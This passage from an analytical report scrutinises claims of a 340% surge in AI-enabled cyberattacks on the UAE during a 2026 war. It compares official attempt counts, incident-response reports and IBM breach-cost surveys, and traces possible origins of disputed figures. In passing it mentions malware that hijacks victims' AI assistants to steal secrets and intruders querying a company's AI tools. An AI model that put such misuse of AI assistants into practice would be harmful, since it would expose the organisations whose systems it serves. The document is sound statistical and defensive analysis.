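| 50,000 (February 2025, key sectors) | 1,100% | 1,500% | 1,180% |
| 90,000 (February 2026, bottom of range) | 567% | 789% | 611% |
| 145,000 (February 2026, middle of range) | 314% | 452% | 341% |
| 200,000 (February 2026, top of range) | 200% | 300% | 220% |

The table contains a rise of 341%. Its closeness to the 340% in Khaleej Times is a coincidence, because it is calculated from the 640,000 figure, which Al Kuwaiti announced more than five months after the newspaper printed its claim. But it shows how easily someone could produce very different headlines from official numbers.

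Gallagher, an insurance broker, described the same rise in one announcement as both "approximately 3.5 times" and a "near tripling". It gave ranges of 90,000 to 200,000 before the war and 600,000 to 800,000 afterwards. The 3.5 seems to come from dividing 700,000, the midpoint of the later range, by 200,000, the top of the earlier one. Dividing by the earlier range's midpoint, 145,000, gives 4.8.

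In April, Al Kuwaiti compared the highest pre-war number with a fairly low wartime one, which made his comparison the most cautious one available for the 2026 figures. If the Council counted in the same way throughout, the true rise was probably between 200% and 450%. Akamai, whose logs don't depend on the UAE government, also recorded a 245% rise in connection attempts in the first two weeks of the war. Both rises would be hard to explain without a real increase in hostile traffic.

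The war less clearly explains why the count stayed high. At a public event in Fujairah, Al Kuwaiti said the country faced about 800,000 attacks a day "even during relatively calm periods", according to The Filipino Times' *UAE faces 800,000 daily cyberattacks amid rising ai-driven threats*. Attackers may have continued automated campaigns they started during the fighting. The Council may also have been monitoring more networks by then.

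### How one person can make thousands of attempts

Software generates most of the entries in such a count. A firewall, which controls the traffic entering a network, can log each connection it blocks. Attackers look for weak points with scanners, programs that try one address after another to see which respond. If a scanner tries 20 services on each of an office network's 256 addresses, the firewall may log 5,120 blocked connections, all from one person running the program once.

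A whole country has far more to scan. Mastercard's *UAE cyber threat landscape analysis* (2025) put the number of "digital assets" in the UAE at about 223,800. A scan that touched each of them once would produce more log entries than the Council reported for a whole day before the war. Many people scan the internet every day, so the Council must be filtering its logs or grouping related entries. It does not appear to have explained how, and a change in its filtering or grouping rules could raise or lower the total even if attackers did nothing new.

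Mastercard reported just over 17,000 cyberattacks on the UAE in 2025. At 90,000 a day, the low end of the Council's range, the total for a year would be about 33 million. Both figures may be accurate, because Mastercard could count as one attack what the Council counts as thousands of attempts.

The Council broke down its count in January 2025, and some of the categories are not attacks. The largest, at 27%, was "incorrect configurations", which are weaknesses in the defender's own network that an attacker may not have noticed. Malware made up 22%, scanning and login attempts 15%, "unauthorized access" 15%, and phishing 10%. Taken literally, the "unauthorized access" figure would mean 30,000 intrusions a day, so the Council must mostly have meant attempts to gain access.

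The way the UAE collects its data could also affect the total. A national operations centre gathers alerts from other centres around the country. When another ministry or bank connects its systems, the count can rise because the centre is monitoring more systems. Two centres may also report the same attack, and it is unclear whether the national centre removes duplicates.

In October the Council warned, in a statement printed by Emarat Al Youm, that more detected attempts did not necessarily mean successful breaches, and instead reflected the country's skill at detecting threats. The warning was fair, though it also served to reassure the public. Some of the wartime rise may therefore come from better detection.

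These counts reveal little about attackers' use of AI. A firewall's log typically contains the time, the sender's address, the destination and the reason for blocking the connection. It can't show whether a chatbot helped write the scanner. The October statement listed AI-supported attacks among the types the Council had blocked, but gave no number for them. In January 2025, more than a year before Al Kuwaiti's remarks about hackers using ChatGPT, the Council had already described attackers using AI to improve malware.

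### The 128 confirmed incidents

In the Council's February statement, Al Kuwaiti said there had been 128 confirmed incidents since the start of 2026. This count is a much better measure of breaches than the number of attempts. It works out to about 2.6 incidents a day over 49 days, or one for every 34,000 to 77,000 attempts.

He gave the types of incident as percentages, which match whole numbers of cases almost exactly.

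| Type of incident | Share | Cases out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Website defacement | 38.3% | 49 |
| Data leak | 25.8% | 33 |
| Data breach | 13.3% | 17 |
| Initial access | 10.2% | 13 |
| Ransomware | 7.8% | 10 |
| Denial of service | 4.7% | 6 |

Data leaks and breaches total 50 over seven weeks, or about one a day. Some of the ransomware cases may also have exposed data. Al Kuwaiti said in the same statement that the UAE had thwarted all the daily attempts without harm to data security, which is hard to reconcile with 50 leaks and breaches.

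Even these incidents may not all be certain. Al Kuwaiti linked 49.2% of them to Telegram, 40.6% to open websites such as forums and marketplaces, and 10.2% to the dark web. This suggests that the Council found many of them by watching what attackers posted. Attackers exaggerate, as Handala did during the war, and "confirmed" could mean anything from a full investigation to a quick look at a sample of stolen files.

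A wartime version of this count would be the best official test of the 340% figure in the UAE. If confirmed incidents had risen by 340%, there would have been about 563 in the next seven weeks. The Council does not seem to have published a wartime count. In October Pereira printed the 128 figure, without its date, next to the 800,000 daily attempts, so a reader could easily mistake it for the wartime total.

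Reporting on the February statement, both Aletihad and Combs (2026), in *Most digital and disinformation threats against UAE are state sponsored*, said that states were behind 71.4% of the threats or attacks. Aletihad's text shows that the figure is a share of groups, because 15 of the 21 hacking groups that the UAE was tracking worked for states. A state group might make a few careful attempts a month while a criminal's scanner makes thousands a day, so state groups could account for a tiny share of attempts.

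The same caution applies to Iran's part in the wartime rise. Al Kuwaiti blamed the Revolutionary Guard for "many" attacks in September, but did not say in his radio interview how many had come from Iran. Everbridge's *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment* (2026) described most of the activity seen by early April as "high-volume and often low-impact", but warned that wiper malware and ransomware could still do real damage to poorly protected organisations. In July, *From missiles to malware* (Hancock, 2026) reported a wave of sophisticated attacks on the UAE's financial sector, which the authorities said they had thwarted.

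### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Israel

Positive Technologies, which Pereira cites, puts the UAE's share of attacks in the region at 35%, so the UAE's figures leave out most of them. The May Dark Reading article reported much larger relative increases elsewhere in the Gulf: 25-fold in Saudi Arabia (a 2,400% rise) and fourfold in Qatar (a 300% rise). These numbers are very hard to compare with the UAE's because daily.dev's *Middle East cyber battle field broadens especially in UAE*, a summary of the article, describes them as increases in "cyber-relevant activity", which could include online discussion of attacks.

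The Saudi figure may well come from such discussion. Cypherleak's count of Telegram posts about cyberattacks in Saudi Arabia started at only 55 and had already grown 16-fold by 6 April. At about 1,375 posts, the increase would have been 25-fold. There is no proof that Dark Reading used a later version of this count, but a 25-fold rise is much more plausible for Telegram posts than for breaches. Because the count started so low, a few busy channels could have produced most of the growth.

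For comparison, Israel's government registered about 1,600 hostile incidents in June 2025 and 4,800 in June 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran cyberattacks on Israel surged in 2026, Israeli cyber chief says* (2026). That is a rise of 200%, the same as the UAE's tripling, though Israel's 4,800 is only 160 incidents a day. Israel was also fighting Iran in June 2025, so a comparison with a peaceful month might have shown a larger rise. The Israeli figures do not separate out attacks that used AI either, and an incident need not be a breach.

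### Fewer hacktivists, more ransomware

Sandle (2026), in *Middle East cyber threats enter a new phase as ransomware surges*, reported in September that hacktivist activity in the region had declined after March while ransomware groups expanded. Yet the UAE was still reporting 600,000 or more attempts a day in August and September. Either other attackers had replaced the hacktivists, or hacktivists had never been responsible for most of the count. The second explanation is quite plausible, since automated scanning, which doesn't depend on political motivation, could account for much of the count.

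The security company CloudSEK recorded 17 "threat intelligence feeds" about ransomware in the Middle East in April 2025 and 357 in June 2026, a 21-fold increase, according to *Ransomware surge in Middle East*. June 2026 had the highest count of the 17 months that CloudSEK studied. *Ransomware activity rises across Middle East as criminal groups attack Gulf* (Essaid, 2026) came out on the same day as Sandle's article and also described a new report on rising ransomware. All three articles may be based on CloudSEK's work, in which case they are one piece of evidence.

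A "feed" here is probably an alert or report about ransomware, and several could concern the same attack. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) reports almost 3,000 ransomware attacks worldwide from July to September, or about 1,000 a month. If each of CloudSEK's 357 feeds were a separate attack, the Middle East alone would have had more than a third of that monthly number in June, which seems far too many.

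The timing suggests a regional factor. *Ransomware Surges in July After Q2 Lull* (Coker, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Comparitech showing that ransomware attacks worldwide slowed in the second quarter, then rose 19% in July. CloudSEK's count for the Middle East peaked in June, before that recovery. Criminals may have seen an opportunity in companies distracted by the war. But CloudSEK's comparison starts in April 2025, ten months before the war, and uses only two months, so it can't show when the growth began. If the count had already reached 200 by January 2026, more than half of the increase would have come before the first strike.

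## Incident-response records: how long intruders stay and how often AI matters

Incident-response firms examine networks that attackers have entered, so their records are a better guide to breaches than the UAE's counts of attempts. These records don't support the Rayad study's dwell time of 387 days. Mandiant, a large firm owned by Google, found that half of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 were noticed within two weeks. The big firms agree that attackers now use AI, mostly to do familiar things faster, but none of them appears to have reported anything like a 340% rise in AI-enabled breaches.

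### Measured dwell times

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* came out in March 2026, the same month as the Khaleej Times article. It covers targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025. The investigations took more than 500,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 250 people. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024.

Suppose seven intrusions lasted 1, 3, 9, 14, 40, 122 and 393 days. The median is the fourth value, 14 days, while the average is about 83 days. A median of 387 days would require at least four of the seven to last that long.

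Organisations that detected the intruder themselves took about nine days to do so, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The median was 25 days when an outsider told them. In 14% of cases the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand money.

The median dwell time was much longer, at 122 days, both for spies and for North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get jobs at foreign companies. Mandiant thinks these cases explain most of the rise from 11 to 14 days. But on Mandiant's figures, even a forensic firm that investigated only espionage would expect a median less than a third as long as the Rayad study's.

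### BRICKSTORM and the 393-day average

Mandiant did report one figure close to 387 days. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (malware that gives an intruder a hidden way back in), lasted 393 days on average. Kutscher (2026) explained in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers install it on network equipment, which usually can't run the security software that protects laptops and servers. This equipment also has little storage, so investigators find few traces on it.

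Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* describes a year-long BRICKSTORM campaign against technology and outsourcing companies. The malware hid its messages inside ordinary encrypted web traffic. The US government has attributed BRICKSTORM to Chinese state hackers.

The two figures are probably close by coincidence. The 393 days for BRICKSTORM is an average, which a few intrusions lasting several years could have raised, while the Rayad study's 387 days is a median. BRICKSTORM is also a single tool used for long-term spying. Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks both attribute its long stays to where and how it hides, and neither attributes them to AI.

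Such long intrusions are also hard to measure. Mandiant warns that companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so they can't tell how a BRICKSTORM intruder got in. For at least half of its cases, the Rayad Group would have needed older evidence, such as backups or file timestamps, and intruders often alter timestamps.

### Whether AI would lengthen or shorten dwell time

AI could help an intruder stay hidden. A language model can write new malware that security software doesn't recognise, or help a foreign spy write like a local employee. Palo Alto Networks warns that an intruder with a stolen password could ask a company's own AI assistant for network maps and administrators' guides, and so make fewer of the mistakes that get intruders caught.

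AI could also shorten dwell time by speeding up attacks in which the intruder reveals the breach, such as extortion. An extortionist who breaks in on Monday and demands money on Tuesday has a dwell time of one day at most. An AI agent that sends several commands a second may also set off alarms that a patient person would avoid. In the cloud intrusion that Sysdig investigated, the attacker lost access in under two hours.

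An intruder who steals data quickly but never demands a ransom may still go unnoticed for months. None of the firms appears to have published a separate dwell time for AI-enabled intrusions, so AI's overall effect on dwell time is unknown.

Even so, 387 days would be surprising under either a loose or a strict definition of "AI-enabled". If the term includes every attacker who used a chatbot for any purpose, AI-enabled intrusions are probably so common that their median should be fairly close to the overall median of 14 days. If it includes only attacks in which an AI agent did the hacking, the known cases are few, and the attackers in them mostly moved quickly.

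### Mandiant's judgement on AI

Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, wrote that the firm did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". Kutscher thought the great majority of successful break-ins still resulted from "fundamental human and systemic failures".

Mandiant reached this view despite finding plenty of AI use by attackers, who used it to research targets, deceive employees and write malware. In one case it investigated, the QUIETVAULT malware, which searches for secrets with the victim's own AI tools, stole digital keys to GitHub and npm, two services that programmers use to share code.

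The judgement is about causes, so it is compatible with IBM's finding that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled. If an attacker enters through an unpatched server and then has a chatbot write a script, the breach is AI-enabled, but the attacker would have got in without AI.

Mandiant's figures on how attackers got in also show little sign of an AI-driven surge. Writing phishing emails is one of the most common criminal uses of AI, yet email phishing fell from 14% of intrusions in 2024 to 6% in 2025. Fraudulent phone calls rose to 11%. Help Net Security's account of the report describes these calls as needing a live person, though some callers may have used cloned voices.

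Google has commercial reasons both to understate and to overstate AI's role in breaches. It sells AI models, so it may prefer not to blame AI, but it also sells AI-based defences, which frightened customers are more likely to buy.

### Palo Alto Networks: many examples, no share

Palo Alto Networks' report is based on more than 750 cases that its incident-response team, Unit 42, handled between 1 October 2024 and 30 September 2025. About 65% of the victims had their headquarters in the United States. The report concludes that in 2025 attackers moved from experimenting with AI to using it routinely, but it does not give the share of cases in which they used AI.

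The evidence consists of individual cases. In one, investigators recovered ransomware scripts with unusually thorough comments and many near-identical versions, which they thought were consistent with AI help. In another, an employee used the company's AI assistant to write and debug an attack on the company's systems. Unit 42 acknowledged that much AI use happens on attackers' own computers, where investigators can't see it.

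The firm also presented faster attacks as a sign of AI. In the fastest quarter of intrusions, attackers stole data within 72 minutes of entry in 2025, down from 285 minutes in 2024. This fourfold increase in speed reflects a change in only a few cases. The share of thefts completed within an hour rose from 19% to 22%, and the median theft in the full dataset still took two days.

Attacks can get faster for reasons other than AI. Mandiant found that when one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another, the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It attributed the drop to closer cooperation, with the first group now installing the second group's tools during the break-in.

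### CrowdStrike: a count of attackers' activity

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives an 89% increase from 2024 to 2025 in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". This appears to include every attack by a group that uses AI, whether or not AI was used in the attack, which is how the withdrawn MIT paper counted ransomware. If a gang carried out 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025, and used AI in ten of them, all 89 extra attacks would count towards the increase.

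The company draws on its monitoring of customers' systems and its tracking of 281 hacking groups. In 82% of its detections in 2025, attackers used no malware and relied on things like stolen passwords and legitimate software. That makes AI use harder to recognise, since many of the known clues come from the style of malicious code.

CrowdStrike also found that criminals' average breakout time fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 in 2025. AI may have contributed, but the average had already fallen from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022, and ChatGPT only came out at the end of that year.

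In August, CrowdStrike (2026) published another report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, including the first four months of the war. In its press release, the company said AI was "now embedded across modern adversary operations" but didn't give the share of attacks that involved it. The report is also hard to compare with earlier editions. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), those editions counted only intrusions in which a person was at the keyboard, while this one also included automated attacks.

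CrowdStrike's August report found that attempts at one kind of phishing, which tricks people into approving an attacker's login with a code, rose 15-fold in six months. That is a rise of 1,400%, so a 340% rise is possible for a single technique that criminals have just taken up. But the report also found that intrusions through fraudulent phone calls only doubled, a rise of 100%, between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The phone-call figure is the closer comparison for a claim about breaches because it counts intrusions rather than attempts.

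### Microsoft: a record that includes the war

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026), released on 1 October, covers the same 12 months and is one of the few large records to include all six months of the reported surge. It draws on more than 165 trillion security signals a day, mostly automatic records from Microsoft's products and services.

In a November summary, Microsoft said that the volume of "AI-orchestrated activity" remained low and that people still meaningfully directed most complex intrusions. It dated the first real-world autonomous attacks to July 2026, more than three months after the Khaleej Times article. But "AI-orchestrated" is a narrow category, and attackers could have used AI for smaller tasks in many other cases.

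Some of Microsoft's other numbers fit a rise in AI use better. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reported that intruders used phishing to get in in 23% of incidents, up from 7% a year earlier. Attacks on public-facing applications rose from 15% to 24%. Coker's article describes AI as a likely contributor to both increases.

The rise in phishing may partly reflect a change in labels. The share of incidents blamed on social engineering, which means deceiving people and normally includes phishing, fell from 15% to 7%. Microsoft must have counted the two separately, and may have moved some cases from social engineering to phishing. Their combined share rose from 22% to 30%, a much smaller change than the rise in phishing alone.

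Microsoft also ranked the UAE sixth in the world for how often cyber activity affected its customers in the first half of 2026, according to Gulf News' *AI, identity attacks reshape cyber threats as UAE faces rising risks* (2026). The ranking suggests the country was a major target during the war, but it does not measure growth in attacks or their use of AI.

### The survey behind the 84% headline

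The October headline that most cyberattacks now involve AI comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report* by Semperis, a security company. Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries about ransomware, but International Business Times applied the result to cyberattacks in general.

The survey's 84% figure combines the 40% of respondents who said they had suffered an AI-based ransomware attack with another 44% who said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. In the second group, the attackers targeted or hijacked the victim's AI and may have used none of their own. Only the 40% clearly fits the usual meaning of an AI-enabled attack, and the headline figure is more than double that.

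Even the 40% depends on what respondents believed, since Semperis surveyed them and didn't examine their systems. Other results also raise doubts about the sample. For example, 19% of victims reported a physical intrusion by the attackers, which is surprisingly high for a crime usually committed from another country.

### Why the answers differ so much

One of Unit 42's cases shows how much the answer to how often AI matters depends on the question asked. An unskilled criminal stole a company's sensitive data but had no plan for getting paid. The criminal asked a language model for an extortion strategy, then recorded a threatening video in bed, visibly drunk, reading the AI's script word for word.

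Unit 42 listed this case as an example of AI use. Mandiant would probably not call the breach a direct result of AI, because the model helped only after the theft. Microsoft would not call it AI-orchestrated. CrowdStrike might count all of this criminal's attacks, including any that didn't use AI. In Semperis' survey, the answer would depend on whether the victim recognised that a chatbot wrote the script.

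| Source | Records | Period | What counts as AI use | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Investigations for clients | January to December 2025 | AI as the direct cause of a breach | Not yet typical in 2025 |
| Palo Alto Networks | More than 750 investigations | October 2024 to September 2025 | Signs of AI in individual cases | "Routine" use, no share given |
| CrowdStrike | Attacks by groups it tracks | 2025 compared with 2024 | The attacker is known to use AI | Attacks up 89% |
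| Microsoft | Signals from its products and services | July 2025 to June 2026 | AI directs the attack | Low volume |
| Semperis | Survey of 1,200 professionals | 2026 survey | An AI-based attack, or an attack on the victim's AI | 84% |

The total also depends on whether analysts count attacks or victims. Microsoft describes malware called s1ngularity, which hijacked AI tools on programmers' computers and leaked about 2,000 passwords and other secrets from 225 victims. An analyst could record that as one AI-enabled attack or as 225 AI-enabled breaches. In a forensic firm's small caseload, that choice could easily produce a rise of several hundred percent.

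### Who and what the records miss

The big incident-response firms' clients, like the Rayad Group's, are not a random sample of victims. Unit 42 acknowledged that its clients were increasingly large organisations with mature security, and that it had emphasised cases that revealed new trends. That emphasis could make AI look more common in its report than in its full caseload. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Semperis and Google also sell cyber defences.

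Dwell-time figures have a further bias because they leave out intruders nobody has found, so the true median for all intrusions is probably longer than 14 days. This bias can't explain the gap between Mandiant's figure and the Rayad study's, because the Rayad Group could also measure only intrusions that someone had found.

The reports don't cover the war. Palo Alto Networks' cases end on 30 September 2025, just as the six months of the reported surge began. *M-Trends 2026* ends on 31 December, two months before the first strikes on Iran, so it excludes any wartime surge and any older intrusions that Gulf companies discovered when they searched their networks in March.

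## Surveys of breached organisations: how common AI is and what breaches cost

IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* study asks breached organisations what happened and what it cost them. In the 2026 edition, the share of malicious breaches in which attackers used AI was about 50% higher than the year before, which is fast growth but far below 340%. The worldwide average cost of a breach was a record, but only 2% higher than in 2024, and the Middle East average was lower than in 2024. The Rayad study's loss of $7.2 million per breach matches an older IBM figure, which IBM had reported as a decrease.

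### How IBM gets its numbers

The Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, carries out the study. IBM pays for it, analyses the results and publishes them. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). That period includes five of the six months behind the 340% figure and at most one day of the war.

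IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) draws on 3,470 interviews that Ponemon's researchers held at 600 organisations, about six at each, with executives, IT staff and others who knew about the breach. They asked about four kinds of cost: detecting and investigating the breach, notifying the people affected, dealing with the aftermath, and lost business. Respondents marked a point on a number line for each cost instead of giving an exact sum, which made companies more willing to answer. Respondents also estimated indirect costs, such as customers who left or never signed up.

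The study counts any event that potentially puts confidential records at risk, so it includes accidents. In the 2025 edition, malicious attacks caused 51% of the breaches, human error 26% and IT failures 23%.

### From one in six to one in four

IBM's 2026 figure for the share of breaches that were AI-enabled is one in four, 56% higher than the 16% in its 2025 report.

The 56% is a rise in the share of malicious breaches that were AI-enabled, not in the number of breaches. Ponemon recruits about 600 breached organisations every year, so its sample can't show whether breaches are becoming more common. If the worldwide number of malicious breaches stayed level, AI-enabled breaches rose by 56%. If it doubled, they rose by about 210%. For AI-enabled breaches to rise by 340%, malicious breaches of all kinds would have had to grow to 2.8 times their earlier number in a year, which people would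 very likely have noticed.

A yearly average could hide a surge in the last few months, but probably not one of 340%. Suppose there were 100 malicious breaches a month from March to September 2025, attackers used AI in 16 of them, and AI-enabled breaches then jumped in October while the other 84 a month stayed level. To bring the share for the whole year up to 25%, AI-enabled breaches would have had to rise to about 45 a month, an increase of 180%. Even with all of the year's growth placed in the five months that favour the newspaper's claim, the increase is only about half of the one reported.

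The survey might have missed part of a late surge, because companies can report only the breaches they have found, and they took 183 days on average to find one. At that pace, a breach that began on 1 February 2026 would have been found in early August, just after IBM published its results. If the study dates breaches by when they were discovered, it would not miss breaches in this way, but many of those it counted would have begun before October.

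The two years' figures may also not be comparable, because the 2025 report described the 16% as a share of all breaches, while the 25% is a share of malicious ones. Accidental breaches have no attacker, so if 16% of all breaches involved attackers using AI, the share among malicious breaches was about 31%, and AI use fell in 2026. More likely, the 2025 wording was loose and both figures have the same base, since IBM itself compared them. But IBM's wording still varies. For example, its *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) describes the 2026 result as more than one in four organisations.

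These percentages are based on fairly small numbers of cases. If about half of the breaches were malicious in both years, the AI-enabled ones rose from roughly 49 to 77. If the samples were random, the 95% margin of error for that rise would run from about 15% to about 115%. The real uncertainty is larger because Ponemon does not choose organisations at random, and IBM warns against applying margins of error to the results.

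### What victims can recognise

Respondents can report AI use only if they noticed it, and some uses are much easier to notice than others. In 2025, 37% of the AI-driven attacks involved AI-generated phishing or similar messages, and 35% involved deepfakes. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Baker Donelson, gives 2026 figures of 45% for deepfakes and 19% each for malware and phishing.

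Combined with the overall shares, these figures imply that deepfake attacks doubled from about 5.6% to 11.3% of breaches, while AI-generated phishing fell from 5.9% to 4.8%. The difference is probably in what companies detect. A company learns about a deepfake when the real executive denies having made the call, whereas an AI-written email looks like any other email. Criminals are unlikely to have used chatbots less for phishing as the chatbots improved, especially since Kaseya found AI-generated content in most phishing campaigns.

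The true share of malicious breaches involving AI is therefore probably higher than one in four. Some of the reported deepfakes may not have involved AI, though. An employee who sent money to an impostor may find it less embarrassing to blame AI than to admit that an ordinary caller fooled them.

AI-enabled breaches appeared about as common in the Middle East as in the rest of the world. IBM's *Average Data Breach Cost in the Middle East Reaches $8 Million* (2026) lists 26% of the region's cases as known to be AI-enabled and 11% as unclear. Even if all the unclear cases were AI-enabled, the regional share would be only 37%. The share of known cases was 25% in Saudi Arabia and 22% in Britain.

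These regional figures are based on very few breaches. In 2025 the Middle East made up 7% of the sample, or about 42 organisations, all in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. If the 2026 sample was similar and half of its breaches were malicious, the 26% is five or six cases, and one more would have raised it by nearly five percentage points. The survey period ended before Iran began firing at the Gulf, so the survey doesn't cover what happened to these companies afterwards.

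### What AI-enabled breaches cost

AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million in the 2026 study, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. In 2025 the two averages were only $50,000 apart, at $4.49 million and $4.44 million.

AI may have made attacks more damaging, but part of the $1 million gap comes from comparing malicious breaches with a group that includes accidents, which tend to cost less. In 2025 a breach caused by an employee's mistake or a system error cost about $3.6 million on average, while one that began with phishing cost $4.8 million. Comparing AI-enabled breaches with other malicious breaches would be fairer. Criminals may also choose richer targets for deepfakes, and those companies would have lost more in any attack.

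IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) presents AI as the force behind rising costs. Judging by IBM's own averages, AI seems to have been only part of the cause. If AI-enabled breaches were a quarter of malicious breaches, and so about an eighth of all breaches, excluding them would lower the 2026 average from $4.99 million to about $4.85 million, still 9% above the 2025 average. If they were a quarter of all breaches, the rest would have cost about $4.65 million on average, 5% more than in 2025. In Britain, the average cost fell even though respondents reported AI in more than a fifth of malicious breaches.

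### Whether costs were at a record

Khaleej Times used the phrase "historic extremes" for breach costs as well as dwell times. But the latest IBM report at the time showed that costs had fallen by 9% worldwide, the first decline in five years, and by about 18% in the Middle East.

The table compares the averages in the last five editions. The Middle East figure for 2022 comes from Arab News' *Data breach costs reach all-time high in Middle East*, converted from 28 million Saudi riyals. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024*.

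| Edition | Worldwide average | Middle East average |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $4.35 million | $7.5 million |
| 2023 | $4.45 million | $8.07 million |
| 2024 | $4.88 million | $8.75 million |
| 2025 | $4.44 million | $7.2 million |
| 2026 | $4.99 million | $8 million |

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) reports a record worldwide average cost per breach, but it is only 2% above the 2024 average, which is less than two years of ordinary inflation would add. The average also reached a new high every year from 2021 to 2024. In the Middle East, costs rose by about 11% between 2025 and 2026 but remained 9% below their 2024 peak. Lost business accounted for more than half of that increase.

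The Rayad study's 48% increase in 18 months equals about 30% a year. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the largest increase for any country in IBM's 2026 edition was 22%, in South Africa. The Rayad Group may have found faster growth because its figure covers large multinationals, while IBM's averages mix organisations of different sizes.

The newspaper's worldwide totals would also require about a third more breaches. At IBM's 2025 average cost, $52 billion corresponds to about 11,700 breaches, and at the 2026 average, $78 billion corresponds to about 15,600. This is a rough guide at best, because IBM leaves out the very large breaches that probably make up much of any worldwide total.

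### A possible origin for the $7.2 million

Both the $7.2 million and the 48% increase can be calculated from figures that IBM had published well before the Khaleej Times article.

The first is in a press release from Dubai, IBM's *Data Breach Costs Drop 18% in the Middle East* (2025), which breaks the regional average into four parts:

| Cost | Average per breach |
|---|---|
| Lost business | SAR 11.63 million |
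| Response after the breach | SAR 7.50 million |
| Detection and investigation | SAR 6.55 million |
| Notification | SAR 1.32 million |
| Total | SAR 27.00 million |

Saudi Arabia fixes its currency at 3.75 riyals to the dollar, so SAR 27 million is $7.2 million. The second figure is the worldwide average of $4.88 million in IBM's *Escalating Data Breach Disruption Pushes Costs to New Highs* (2024), and adding 48% to it gives $7.2 million. The dates also match, because $4.88 million was still IBM's latest worldwide average in the autumn of 2024, 18 months before the article.

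If someone did calculate the increase this way, there was no real increase. The calculation compares the Middle East in 2025 with the whole world in 2024, and breaches already cost far more in the Middle East. Comparing the Middle East in both years gives the 18% fall reported in the title of IBM's press release.

In July, Security Management, a magazine for the security industry, mistook a difference between two groups of breaches for growth over time. It reported that the average breach now cost $6 million, "up from the $4.99 million average of a year ago". Both numbers came from the 2026 study, where $6 million was the average for AI-enabled breaches and $4.99 million was the average for all breaches.

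The match suggests where the Rayad study's figures may have come from, but doesn't prove it. IBM publishes dozens of averages a year, by country, industry and type of attack, so almost any plausible loss will match some of them by chance. For example, IBM's *Average Data Breach Cost in Saudi Arabia Reaches SAR 27 Million* (2026) contains the same sum, but it came out in August and can't be the source of a number printed in March.

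Some details also count against the idea. The quotation from the Rayad study refers to large multinationals, but IBM did not describe its Middle East sample that way. IBM's global report also gave the 2025 regional average as $7.29 million, so only someone who started from the riyal figure would have arrived at $7.2 million.

The 48% makes coincidence less likely, because working back from it gives the best-known number in the 2024 report. Ayub also cited IBM research when Khaleej Times interviewed him in May, so he evidently followed IBM's work. It seems quite possible that the Rayad Group, or someone who summarised its study, mixed IBM's averages with the study's findings. But a genuine study of large companies could have produced the same two numbers, and borrowed cost figures would not explain the 387 days or the 340%.

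### How far to trust the survey

IBM's study also has serious weaknesses. It depends on what people at breached companies remember, know and are willing to tell an interviewer. Florêncio and Herley found the same problem throughout research on cybercrime losses. IBM acknowledges that respondents may not have answered accurately or truthfully.

Recruitment is another weakness. Ponemon selects the organisations by judgement and did not test whether those that refused to take part had different costs. IBM believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. Ponemon also recruits a different group each year. It matches them by industry, size and location, but some of the year-to-year change may still come from differences between the groups. This matters most in regions with small samples. The 2026 sample for Benelux (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) had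 only 34 organisations (IBM, 2026), so the 16% rise in its average cost could reflect a few expensive cases.

The study also leaves out very small and very large breaches. In 2026 the breaches it included ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records. The Change Healthcare breach, which affected 192.7 million people, was about 1,700 times the size of the largest of them. Leaving out such cases stops one huge loss from dominating the average, but the average then can't show how much the worst breaches cost. IBM's headline figures are averages, whereas the Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration Per Record* recommends publishing at least the median loss and a figure for extreme losses, such as the level that only 5% of cases exceed.

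IBM sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its web page about AI-powered attackers ends with links to several of these products. Its customers' security teams may like large numbers too, since SecureWorld says they "quietly use" the report "to justify next year's budget". In a follow-up survey in May 2026, 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after hearing about the hacking abilities of the most advanced AI models, while only 64% had planned to do so after their own breach.

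IBM reported lower breach costs in 2025 despite the same interest, although it credited much of the fall to AI-powered defences, which it also sells.

Even with these faults, the IBM study is much easier to check than the Rayad study, because IBM publishes the number of organisations, the dates, the definition of a breach, the method and a list of limitations. Readers can add up the four costs, compare one year with the next and notice that the 16% and the 25% may be percentages of different totals.

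Outsiders can't check the interviews, which are confidential. This has caused arguments before. About a decade ago, Verizon's annual report on data breaches criticised the Ponemon Institute's cost estimates. Ponemon replied that nobody from Verizon had called to confirm the report's assumptions about its method, and that the estimates came from data collected inside companies. That may well be true, but outsiders still have to take the companies' answers on trust.

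## Breach reports to regulators and official warnings later in 2026

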